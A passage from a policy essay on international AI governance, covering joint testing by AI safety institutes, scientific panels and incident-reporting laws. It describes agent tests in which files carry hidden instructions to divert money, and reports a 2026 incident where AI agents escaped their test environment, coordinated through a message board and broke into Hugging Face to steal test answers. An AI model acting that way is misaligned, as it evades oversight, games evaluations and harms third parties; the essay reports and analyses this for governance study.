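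A network could survive this kind of division, but it would depend heavily on whoever connected the two sides. If ten bodies in a Western group and ten in a Chinese-led group exchange results only through one UN office, all 100 pairings across the divide rely on that office. A government that can block the office's budget can therefore cut off all exchange between the two groups.

### Three meanings of safety

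Even bodies that exchange results may not mean the same thing by them. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined official EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 to see which words tend to appear alongside "safety".

They moved a 15-word window through the texts and counted how often two terms appeared in it together. They then compared the result with chance, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means the terms always appear together. If two words each appear in 10% of the windows, chance alone would put them together in 1%, for a score of 0. If they appear together in 5%, the score is about 0.54.

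In the EU's texts, safety was most closely associated with health (0.52), as in the rules for machinery or medical devices. In the American texts, it was associated with robustness (0.38) and reliability (0.34), which are engineering terms. The Chinese word *anquan* was associated with stability (0.24), followed by testing and people's rights and interests. Guo and Zhang infer that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

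The three results are not equally reliable. "Health" appears 83 times in the European texts. In the American texts, "robustness" fell in exactly 15 of the sliding windows, the number that a single use of a word produces, so the strongest American association seems to depend on one use. "Safety" appears only 26 times in the American texts, which also included the executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security, which English texts can distinguish, so some of the difference comes from the language rather than policy.

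Guo and Zhang claim much more than these counts support when they call the three systems structurally incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists for translating one system's results into another's. They also think this undermines explanations based on rivalry, since the three governments are not competing over the same thing, but governments can compete for the same chips even if they mean different things by safety.

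A weaker version of the finding still matters for a shared interface. Suppose a European body certifies a model as safe for users' health and rights, an American laboratory finds it reliable under stress, and a Chinese office concludes that its answers will not threaten public order. A regulator could not learn from these three passes in a common database whether the model can break into a factory's control software. Regulators in all three places would interpret a result such as "12 successes in 40 attempts, with these tools and these safeguards" in much the same way.

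The interface should therefore transmit measurements and let each jurisdiction make its own judgment. Mutual recognition is much harder when definitions differ, because accepting a foreign certificate means accepting the foreign definition. If governments do agree on one definition, it will probably be the one used in the market that companies most need.

### Companies as gatekeepers

An agreed format is of little use to a laboratory that can't examine the model. In late 2026, two of the leading developers gave outside assessors access on terms that each company had agreed with them.

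In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

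These terms are generous compared with refusing access, and the right to publish is valuable. But the company can still limit the evidence at several points. It decides whom to admit. The agreed scope leaves out some questions, and readers may never learn which ones. Redaction is a subtler problem, because some of what a regulator needs to use a test result, such as how the safeguards work or how the assessor got round them, is also what a company can most plausibly call confidential. Delay can make a report obsolete. If a developer replaces its model every four months and an assessment takes two, a further two-month delay means the findings appear just as customers move to the next version.

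Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners have legal authority. A bank cannot choose a different supervisor because it dislikes the questions, or remove passages from the supervisor's findings. An assessor whose access depends on an agreement has to consider how its findings might affect the next one. Nothing in these terms suggests that either company has interfered with a finding, but a network that relied on them would have no remedy if a company did.

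Power can work inside a network as well, through unequal roles in joint tests or conflicts of interest on a scientific panel.

### Expertise as a check on power

Supporters of a distributed network can reply, as Komaitis does, that concentrated power makes spreading expertise more urgent. Without staff who can understand a test report, a regulator has to accept the developer's account of it, whatever the law requires. Competent staff can ask for the missing test conditions and notice when the answer is evasive. Chesterman's examples support part of this reply, because a state's power over its market is of little use unless somebody can tell it which products to keep out.

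Outsiders can gather some of that knowledge without a company's permission. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open model, and a hospital can record how a chatbot responds to its patients. Publishing these findings could affect what customers buy and what courts believe. The findings are much less likely to settle whether an unreleased model is dangerous, because outsiders need the company's permission to examine it.

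How much dispersed expertise helps also depends on who chooses the tester. Suppose five laboratories can each test a model, and they find 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of its faults. A company that can choose its tester and wants few faults reported picks the first, so half the faults stay hidden however good the other laboratories are. If a regulator picks one at random, the test finds 70% of the faults on average. If all five test the model and their misses are independent, together they find more than 99%.

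The laboratories have the same skills in each case, but their right of access differs. Governments that control large markets could make access a condition of sale, and they would need the laboratories' help to know what access to demand. METR appears on both companies' lists, which suggests that few outsiders can do this work yet.

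## Can separate bodies produce one usable result?

METR and the other organisations that assess Anthropic and OpenAI are private and work on terms the companies agreed to. Governments have their own testers in the AI safety institutes. The Network that links these institutes published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. These exercises are the most direct evidence so far on whether separate bodies can divide AI governance work and combine the results.

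Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership was the same in July 2026. At its first meeting, in San Francisco that November, the Network described its members as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, unlike the European AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network.

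### Getting the same answer from the same test

In the late 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public set of school maths problems. The model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test and 89.9% in Singapore's. The three teams found the cause by exchanging code and logs and reading the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their programs differed in how they picked the answer out of the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If a law had required 92%, these small differences in code would have made the same model fail in Singapore and pass in the other two countries.

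Scores on a reading test differed more widely, and there was no error to fix. On a scale that combines precision and completeness, the American institute measured 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. Their score was closer to the best the model could do, while the British score was closer to what a user with basic instructions might get, so a regulator would need to know which kind of score it had.

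Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the Network published in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Singapore ran all the tests. A third model graded the answers, and reviewers at the institutes then graded them by hand. The reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

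The automated grader and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Usually the model gave a warning followed by the harmful help, and the grader judged the answer acceptable because of the warning. For example, when asked whether a named man's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test, one model mentioned ethical considerations and then explained what the sample would need.

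Human reviewers had difficulties too. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to make the models infringe its copyright could not test for infringement there. Using the same prompts therefore did not guarantee that reviewers were testing for the same thing, because what counted as harm depended on the reviewer's location.

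### The exercise on AI agents

In July 2025 the Network moved on to testing agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although the cybersecurity tests ran on code from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the American safety institute. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The table shows who did what in the exercise's two strands.

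| Work | Leaks of sensitive information, and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Singapore | Britain |
| Supplying tasks | Singapore, mostly from public tests, with additions from France and Kenya | None needed, since the strand used two public tests |
| Translating | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | None |
| Running the models | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Britain, the European AI Office, Australia |
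| Checking the results | The translating institutes, each in its own language. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's English labels | Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the European AI Office read transcripts |

Singapore's strand covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu, with 156 tasks in each. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, the user asked for something ordinary, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it didn't carry out that instruction. The remaining tasks were harmless requests that contained a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which included a password. All the tools were simulated.

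Two models worked as agents. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and open. Two others, Models C and D, acted as judges of what the agents had done. Human reviewers labelled the same runs, and the organisers calculated two figures:

pass rate = tasks that human reviewers marked as passes / all tasks

discrepancy rate = tasks on which judge and reviewer disagreed / tasks that the reviewer could label

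Model A's pass rate averaged about 46% and ranged from 33% to 57% across the languages. Model B's averaged 23% and ranged from 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a rate of 46% by about eight points either way. Many of the gaps between languages therefore mean little. English scored slightly higher overall, but only because of Model A.

The pass rate also mixes safety with skill. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused or if it couldn't operate the tools, and tool failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Hidden instructions worked less often on Model B in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute attributed this to incompetence, since the models often failed to carry out instructions they had accepted, and it expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate for such different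 tasks was extremely difficult to interpret and that each kind of task should have its own rate.

The judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks for Model C and 23% to 41% for Model D. The rates were generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one run, a judge labelled a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. The size of these errors matters for automating such tests, because if reviewers pass 46 of 100 tasks and a judge disagrees with them on 23 of the 100, the judge's pass rate could be anything from 23% to 69%, depending on the direction of its errors.

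In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, the European AI Office and Australia examined how much a result depends on the test setup. They gave two open models, E and F, the same starting conditions and then changed one setting at a time. The tasks were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The choice of puzzles mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the tasks in the easier collection and 10.5% in the harder one, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), produced almost no extra successes. Running each task ten times instead of five reduced the uncertainty only slightly.

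The testers' mistakes also lowered the scores. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. In a test of dangerous abilities, errors like these make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model breaks into factory control software in 9 of 40 attempts, or 22.5%, just under a limit of 25%. If a missing file had made success impossible in eight of the 40, the correct figure would be 9 of 32, or 28%, which is over the limit.

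Organisers can also introduce errors when they combine the findings. In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, hurt Model E and left Model F largely unaffected. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, and so does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the summary on the British institute's website. The general advice to tune the settings for each model before testing still holds, but anyone who relied on the summary to set up a test of these two models would have been careful about temperature with the wrong model.

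### What one exercise changed in the next

The joint tests contain some of the clearest examples of feedback in AI governance, since the same institutes ran them within about nine months and recorded what they learned. After the trouble with the maths problems, the organisers of the 2025 cybersecurity tests agreed on all their prompts before starting. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this shortened the review and saved them from reconciling results afterwards. The pilot had also shown that Llama did much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English, and members concluded that they needed native speakers, who then took part in the next exercise.

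For the agent exercise, Singapore then used two judges instead of one. Reviewers no longer saw the judge's verdict next to the answer they were labelling, because some had complained that it might influence them. They also recorded whether an agent had invented facts, contradicted itself or switched into another language, which made it easier to tell a dangerous agent from a confused one.

Other lessons were not applied. Vij and colleagues had recommended several runs in every language, but Singapore's strand of the agent exercise again relied on one run. They had also asked for clearer rules on borderline cases. Five months later, reviewers still disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and Seah and colleagues repeated the recommendation. These changes are harder to make than hiding a column in a spreadsheet, because more runs take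 time and money, and clearer rules require experts from nine governments to agree on what harm is.

The move to a common platform also made errors harder to detect. In the pilot, all three institutes ran the same test, and they discovered Singapore's error because their results didn't match. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran everything, and only Australia and Japan repeated part of it, so most of the languages had no second set of results to compare.

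### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Most of the work in Singapore's strand was pooled or sequential. Each institute labelled its own language and sent the labels back to Singapore for analysis. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined how this arrangement affected the participants' independence. They used the published reports to code each institute's role in each exercise, producing 29 records.

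The researchers distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. An institute can hold a small share of it by contributing tasks to someone else's framework. Infrastructure authority is control over the resources a test needs, including computing power, data, money and access to the models. Combining the two gives four configurations, which the researchers also applied to 12 evaluation projects in Africa.

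| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that tested speech recognition on grant-funded computers |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages that ran on credits from Google and OpenAI |
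| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The European AI Office in the agent exercise |
| Extractive collaboration | Others, at least in part | Others | Kenya's institute in the agent exercise |

In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Singapore and Britain led and ran models every time. Japan, which co-led the multilingual exercise, is a weaker example because it only repeated Singapore's tests in Japanese. Of the other members, Australia, France, South Korea and the European AI Office each ran models at least once. Kenya and Canada have no documented run in any exercise.

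Kenya's role grew. In the multilingual exercise, it labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the agent exercise, it also wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the accompanying tools, and its staff are among the report's authors. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them using its own framework. No public document gives Kenya's institute the right to rerun them on a newer model.

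"Extractive" is a strong word for this. Canada's institute held no more authority than Kenya's, and Canada is one of the richest countries in the Network, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Either institute may have preferred to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published documents can't show whether an institute chose its role, and that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The pilot's report names only its three leaders, which leaves seven of the 29 records almost empty.

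They also point out that the judges in the agent exercise did worst in the languages of participants with the least control. The evidence for a link between control and the judges' performance is thin. Singapore, which had the most control, was responsible for analysing Hindi. In the multilingual exercise, the worst language was Japanese, although Japan was a co-leader. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement above 5%.

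In the African projects, teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. But that ability matters because developers release new models every few months, and a laboratory that can't rerun its own test can't tell whether last year's result still holds. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and receive direct access to the models.

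### From joint tests to common guidance

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise up to October 2026. The Network turned to writing down its methods instead. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members agreed at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 to concentrate on the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI. They also removed "safety" from the Network's name.

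UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that they published the following February. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Several of these points resemble lessons from the pilot. Britain became the Network's coordinator for 2026, with the job of turning the eight points into more detailed guidance.

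The American account of the same agreement was more reserved. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and noted that it reflected much of CAISI's own work. It added that CAISI took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. An advantage of working on methods is that members with very different aims can still agree on matters such as how to report a margin of error.

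The Network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, published the guidance in July 2026, when it met in Seoul. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) is for third-party evaluators and builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. It follows the steps of an evaluation. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the contents: choosing objectives and tests, making results comparable, getting a model to show what it can really do, and keeping logs and fixing bugs. An evaluator who followed the guidance would probably avoid the pilot's mismatch in maths scores.

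The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers less than the exercises did. It deals with tests that score answers without direct human judgement, often by using another model. Human reviewers had often disputed such scores when the task was in Telugu or the model was acting as an agent. Members plan to cover agents in later guidance.

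Individual institutes published their own answers to some harder questions. Singapore's wrote about testing whole AI systems, not just the models inside them. Canada's argued for being as open as possible about methods, except for details that could help an attacker. France's discussed what to do first when time and money are short. The Canadian contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, lists a further post from the European AI Office's safety unit. This is a sensible way to use separate bodies because each can take a position without waiting for nine others to approve it, though each answer remains a single institute's until the Network adopts it.

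The three exercises and the guidance are good evidence that separate institutes can build an interface for test results. The institutes compared methods, found errors in one another's work, changed their procedures and wrote the results down without a central authority. But the conditions were favourable, because no company stood to lose a sale and no government had to accept a foreign verdict on a product.

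Nobody could have used the results to decide whether to allow a particular model onto the market. The reports on the multilingual and agent exercises do not identify which model got which safety score, so a regulator alarmed by Model B's 23% could not tell which model that was. The Network warned readers not to treat the multilingual results as a sign that any system was fit for release. No standards body had set a pass mark. In February 2026 members were still undecided on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an explanation of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. Without one, a regulator who learns that an agent solves 10.5% of a set of hard puzzles cannot tell whether that ability puts a factory in danger.

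France's institute came closest to addressing this problem in its advice on priorities. It recommended that evaluators first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and what results would change the next step. The organisers of the joint tests had a clear decision in mind, but it was their own decision about how to test the next model.

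## Do findings reach those who decide?

A minister deciding whether to restrict a model will not read the Network's test transcripts, so someone has to combine them with other evidence and judge how much they prove. Two international groups of scientists now do this for governments. Several laws also require developers to report serious accidents directly to governments.

### Two scientific assessments

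Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the second full edition came out in 2026, according to Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published*. Under the first edition's rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair chooses the writers, sets the scope and decides the final wording. Governments nominate advisers, who meet at least twice to comment on drafts. Advisers who still disagree with the near-final text can add their views in a footnote or an appendix. The writers summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

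In July 2025 the advisory panel for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* had seats for 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, though Australia had not yet filled its seat. According to the panel's membership list, members also promote the report's findings at home. The same person can therefore take a government's doubts to the report's chair and bring the chair's conclusions back. Few other links in AI governance are designed to carry information both ways, and this one depends on advisers having some influence at home.

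The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and more than 2,600 people applied to join. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. Guterres recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No country may have more than two members. Euronews (2026) quoted an objection that the panel was "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate".

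The UN Scientific Panel on AI elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, at its first meeting on 3 March 2026, according to its *FAQ*. The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Besides safety, the report covers subjects including jobs, farming, human rights, children and the environment, but the Assembly barred the panel from military subjects. One of the report's main findings is that policymakers need evidence before they act, but may get it too late.

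The two assessments overlap most on what advanced models can do and how they might cause harm. Bengio has led both, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If each relied on 100 studies and 80 were the same, a government that read both would have evidence from 120 studies, not 200. The UN panel adds a wider range of subjects, and it also has a forum of governments to report to.

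### How the climate panel works with governments

The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the questions it examines and review its drafts, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They also approve its summary for policymakers line by line (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). The table compares the three procedures.

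| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The chair, with advice | The panel, within a broad mandate | Governments and experts |
| Who settles the wording | The chair | The panel, by broad consensus | Experts for the full report, governments for the summary |
| What governments can do before publication | Comment through their advisers and record a dissent | Nothing formal | Review drafts and approve the summary |
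| Time between main reports | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

An AI panel could not work at the IPCC's speed. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. That length would grow by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in one year, and more than a thousandfold in six years even at the slower rate. The first chapters of an IPCC-style report would therefore be too outdated to use by the time governments approved the last.

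But the IPCC's procedure also has the advantage that officials read the text they argue over, and their governments will find it awkward to disown that text later. No government had to read the AI panel's report before publication. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls that these countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Assembly then left the panel to write most of its own rules.

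The panel has since offered to take on new tasks from member states. This would restore the more useful half of the IPCC's arrangement, in which governments ask the questions, without letting them edit the answers.

### Donors, employers and overlapping roles

The panel operates at a distance from governments, but it still has ties to companies and donors. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the preliminary report included no individual declarations. The report named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions.

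Tucker and colleagues did not think this showed that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted it to publish members' declarations of interest, set rules for when members must step aside, and show where members disagreed. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its own confidential and has a standing committee review them. Either approach would let someone outside the panel's leadership check for conflicts.

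The dispute grew in September. On the 21st, the panel released its first thematic brief, about an accident at OpenAI. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A conflict of interest is a reason to check a finding, but it doesn't prove that anyone altered it. The brief was critical of OpenAI. It concluded that the company's staff had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own.

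Conflicts can also arise between bodies that each follow their own rules. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) notes that Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, joined the advisory board of a British funding programme and leads a project that the programme funds. In April 2025 the British government also announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, and gave his role as chair as a reason. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed but asks who checks them in combination. A network of specialist bodies is especially exposed to this problem because many bodies need advice from the same few experts and none is responsible for reviewing all of an expert's roles.

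### From Geneva to New York

The UN panel must present its findings each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By then, participants had had the panel's report for only five days. They discussed its findings in four thematic groups, ITU reported.

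The co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas. One was the need for countries to have the capacity to use AI well, not just access to it, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the summary, as quoted in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

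The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also lead talks among governments to agree on common priorities. The results will feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact that September. The NYU Center on International Cooperation proposes that the co-chairs use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" in planning these talks and the Dialogue. The Center's earlier piece, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), argued that work between sessions would determine whether wide attendance led to any shared understanding. The panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account.

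Together, these steps would let information travel both ways, but they could still fail because of timing. If the panel again publishes a few days before the session, its report will come too late to guide talks that began months earlier. It could avoid this by issuing short briefs on the co-chairs' chosen themes during the winter. Governments could also send the panel written questions from their talks, and the panel could report in May on which ones the evidence had answered. Without such a record, nobody will know whether the Dialogue used the science or only heard it presented.

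### What the testing institutes can share

Both assessments rely on existing research, so neither can make much use of a test result that an institute does not share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considered what the British and American institutes should give the rest of the Network. These two had the most to share because they had the closest contact with leading developers.

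Thurnherr proposes that the institutes share a kind of information by default if it contains nothing sensitive or proprietary and if leaking it could not help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If it fails either test, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one by one.

| Information | Advice | Main consideration |
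|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Share | Other institutes avoid repeating work |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Share | Similar standards give developers less reason to move to lenient countries |
| Testing software | Share | Others can start testing sooner |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Share | Countries will need them for any international reporting system |
| Early research results | Case by case | Some could help developers build more capable models |
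| Forecasts of abilities and risks | Case by case | Attackers could learn which abilities to look for |
| Detailed test methods | Case by case | Attackers could use them to draw out dangerous abilities |
| Test results for models already released | Case by case | Details build trust between institutes but may anger developers |
| Test results for unreleased models | Withhold | Commercial or foreign rivals could benefit from a leak |
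| Access to unreleased models | Withhold | The same |
| Model weights and other company secrets | Withhold | Rivals could catch up, and criminals could misuse the model |
| Reports of cyberattacks on developers | Withhold, except perhaps in outline | Details could reveal weaknesses that others could exploit |

Under this scheme, a foreign government would not get the information it most needs before a model is released. In the hypothetical case, the laboratory could send every member its testing software and its definition of a break-in. But most members would learn only after a model was on sale, if at all, that it had broken into industrial control software.

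Thurnherr has good reasons for caution about sharing results. If each institute has an independent 2% chance of leaking a result, telling all nine other members of the Network carries a risk of 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, compared with 2% for telling one partner. After a leak, the institute that shared the result could also lose its access to models, which depended on developers' goodwill. Thurnherr expected this second risk to change if governments gave institutes the power to demand information.

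Sharing can also do harm without a leak. Institutes that use the same methods can miss the same problems, and a research plan is harder to change once several partners have built on it. Thurnherr's ratings are one researcher's judgement of very broad categories, and many of them are "unclear". An institute could reduce the conflict by telling the others that it has found a serious problem in an unreleased model and whom to contact, without giving the details.

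### One breach under several definitions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. These deadlines apply only to incidents the laws cover. On 10 August a senior official from the California office told a hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

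California, New York and Illinois each have their own definition of a critical safety incident. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it is "far from clear" whether the breach would meet those definitions. OpenAI filed a report under the EU's AI Act, which requires reports of "serious incidents". Hennis (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026) doubted that it had to. Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) argues that the Act covered this breach but may not cover future ones.

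| Channel | What it covers | Deadline | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Below the threshold, according to a state official |
| New York | Critical safety incidents, under its own definition | 72 hours | Happened before the law took effect |
| European Union | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | OpenAI filed a report |
| OECD incident monitor | Mostly incidents in the press | None | Widely covered in the press |

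The OECD's monitor doesn't need a developer's cooperation, but it can only collect what is already public. Companies use the Hiroshima reporting framework to describe their general practices, so it can't replace prompt notice of an accident.

Adding up the official reports would give a misleading total. The breach counts as zero incidents in California and one in Brussels. If New York and Illinois had also received reports, the total would be three unless the authorities gave the breach a common case number. The authorities would have to agree on which events to report before a shared form could solve this.

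The authorities cannot include every incident, either. Dempsey writes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that other leading developers reported similar behaviour after the breach became public, amounting by one account to tens of thousands of incidents. If an office received 20,000 reports in a year, it would need between five and six full-time staff to spend half an hour on each, or almost 90 to spend a working day on each. It would be more practical to require a short notice for most incidents and a full report for the worst, but the authorities would still have to define which incidents count as the worst.

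### How information returns

Even a report that meets the threshold may not be shared widely. California's emergency office or attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider trade secrets and security, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The law does not list foreign regulators, the Network or the UN panel as recipients. The emergency office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center also has a confidential channel for developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Those summaries could be especially valuable to scientists, because the Hugging Face breach began inside a company.

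The UN panel could study the breach because OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public. If OpenAI had chosen to send the same facts only to a confidential state office, the panel might never have seen them. The panel's brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), came out about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. This was fast, but Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

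Regulators can also question developers directly. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the European AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about security incidents during cybersecurity tests. The office was also in contact with OpenAI about a separate incident, known as RubyGems, for which the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Information can go both ways in these exchanges, since the office can tell a developer what is missing and ask again. But it stays between one regulator and the companies it supervises unless the office passes on what it learns.

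California lawmakers learned about the gap in their law from a public hearing and from OpenAI, which asked the state to toughen the law after once fighting it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is the kind of feedback the network model needs, because evidence of how a rule worked reached the people who can change it. But OpenAI has an interest in how they change it, since any new reporting duties would also apply to its competitors. An official record of incidents that fell just below the threshold would give lawmakers evidence that doesn't depend on which changes a company wants.

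## Do many separate bodies learn from one another?

California's lawmakers could learn from the Hugging Face breach because it exposed a gap in their own law. Supporters of a distributed network hope governments will also notice and copy what works elsewhere, which is harder. Critics expect the separate bodies to repeat each other's work while companies look for the most lenient one.

### A hundred institutions with similar jobs

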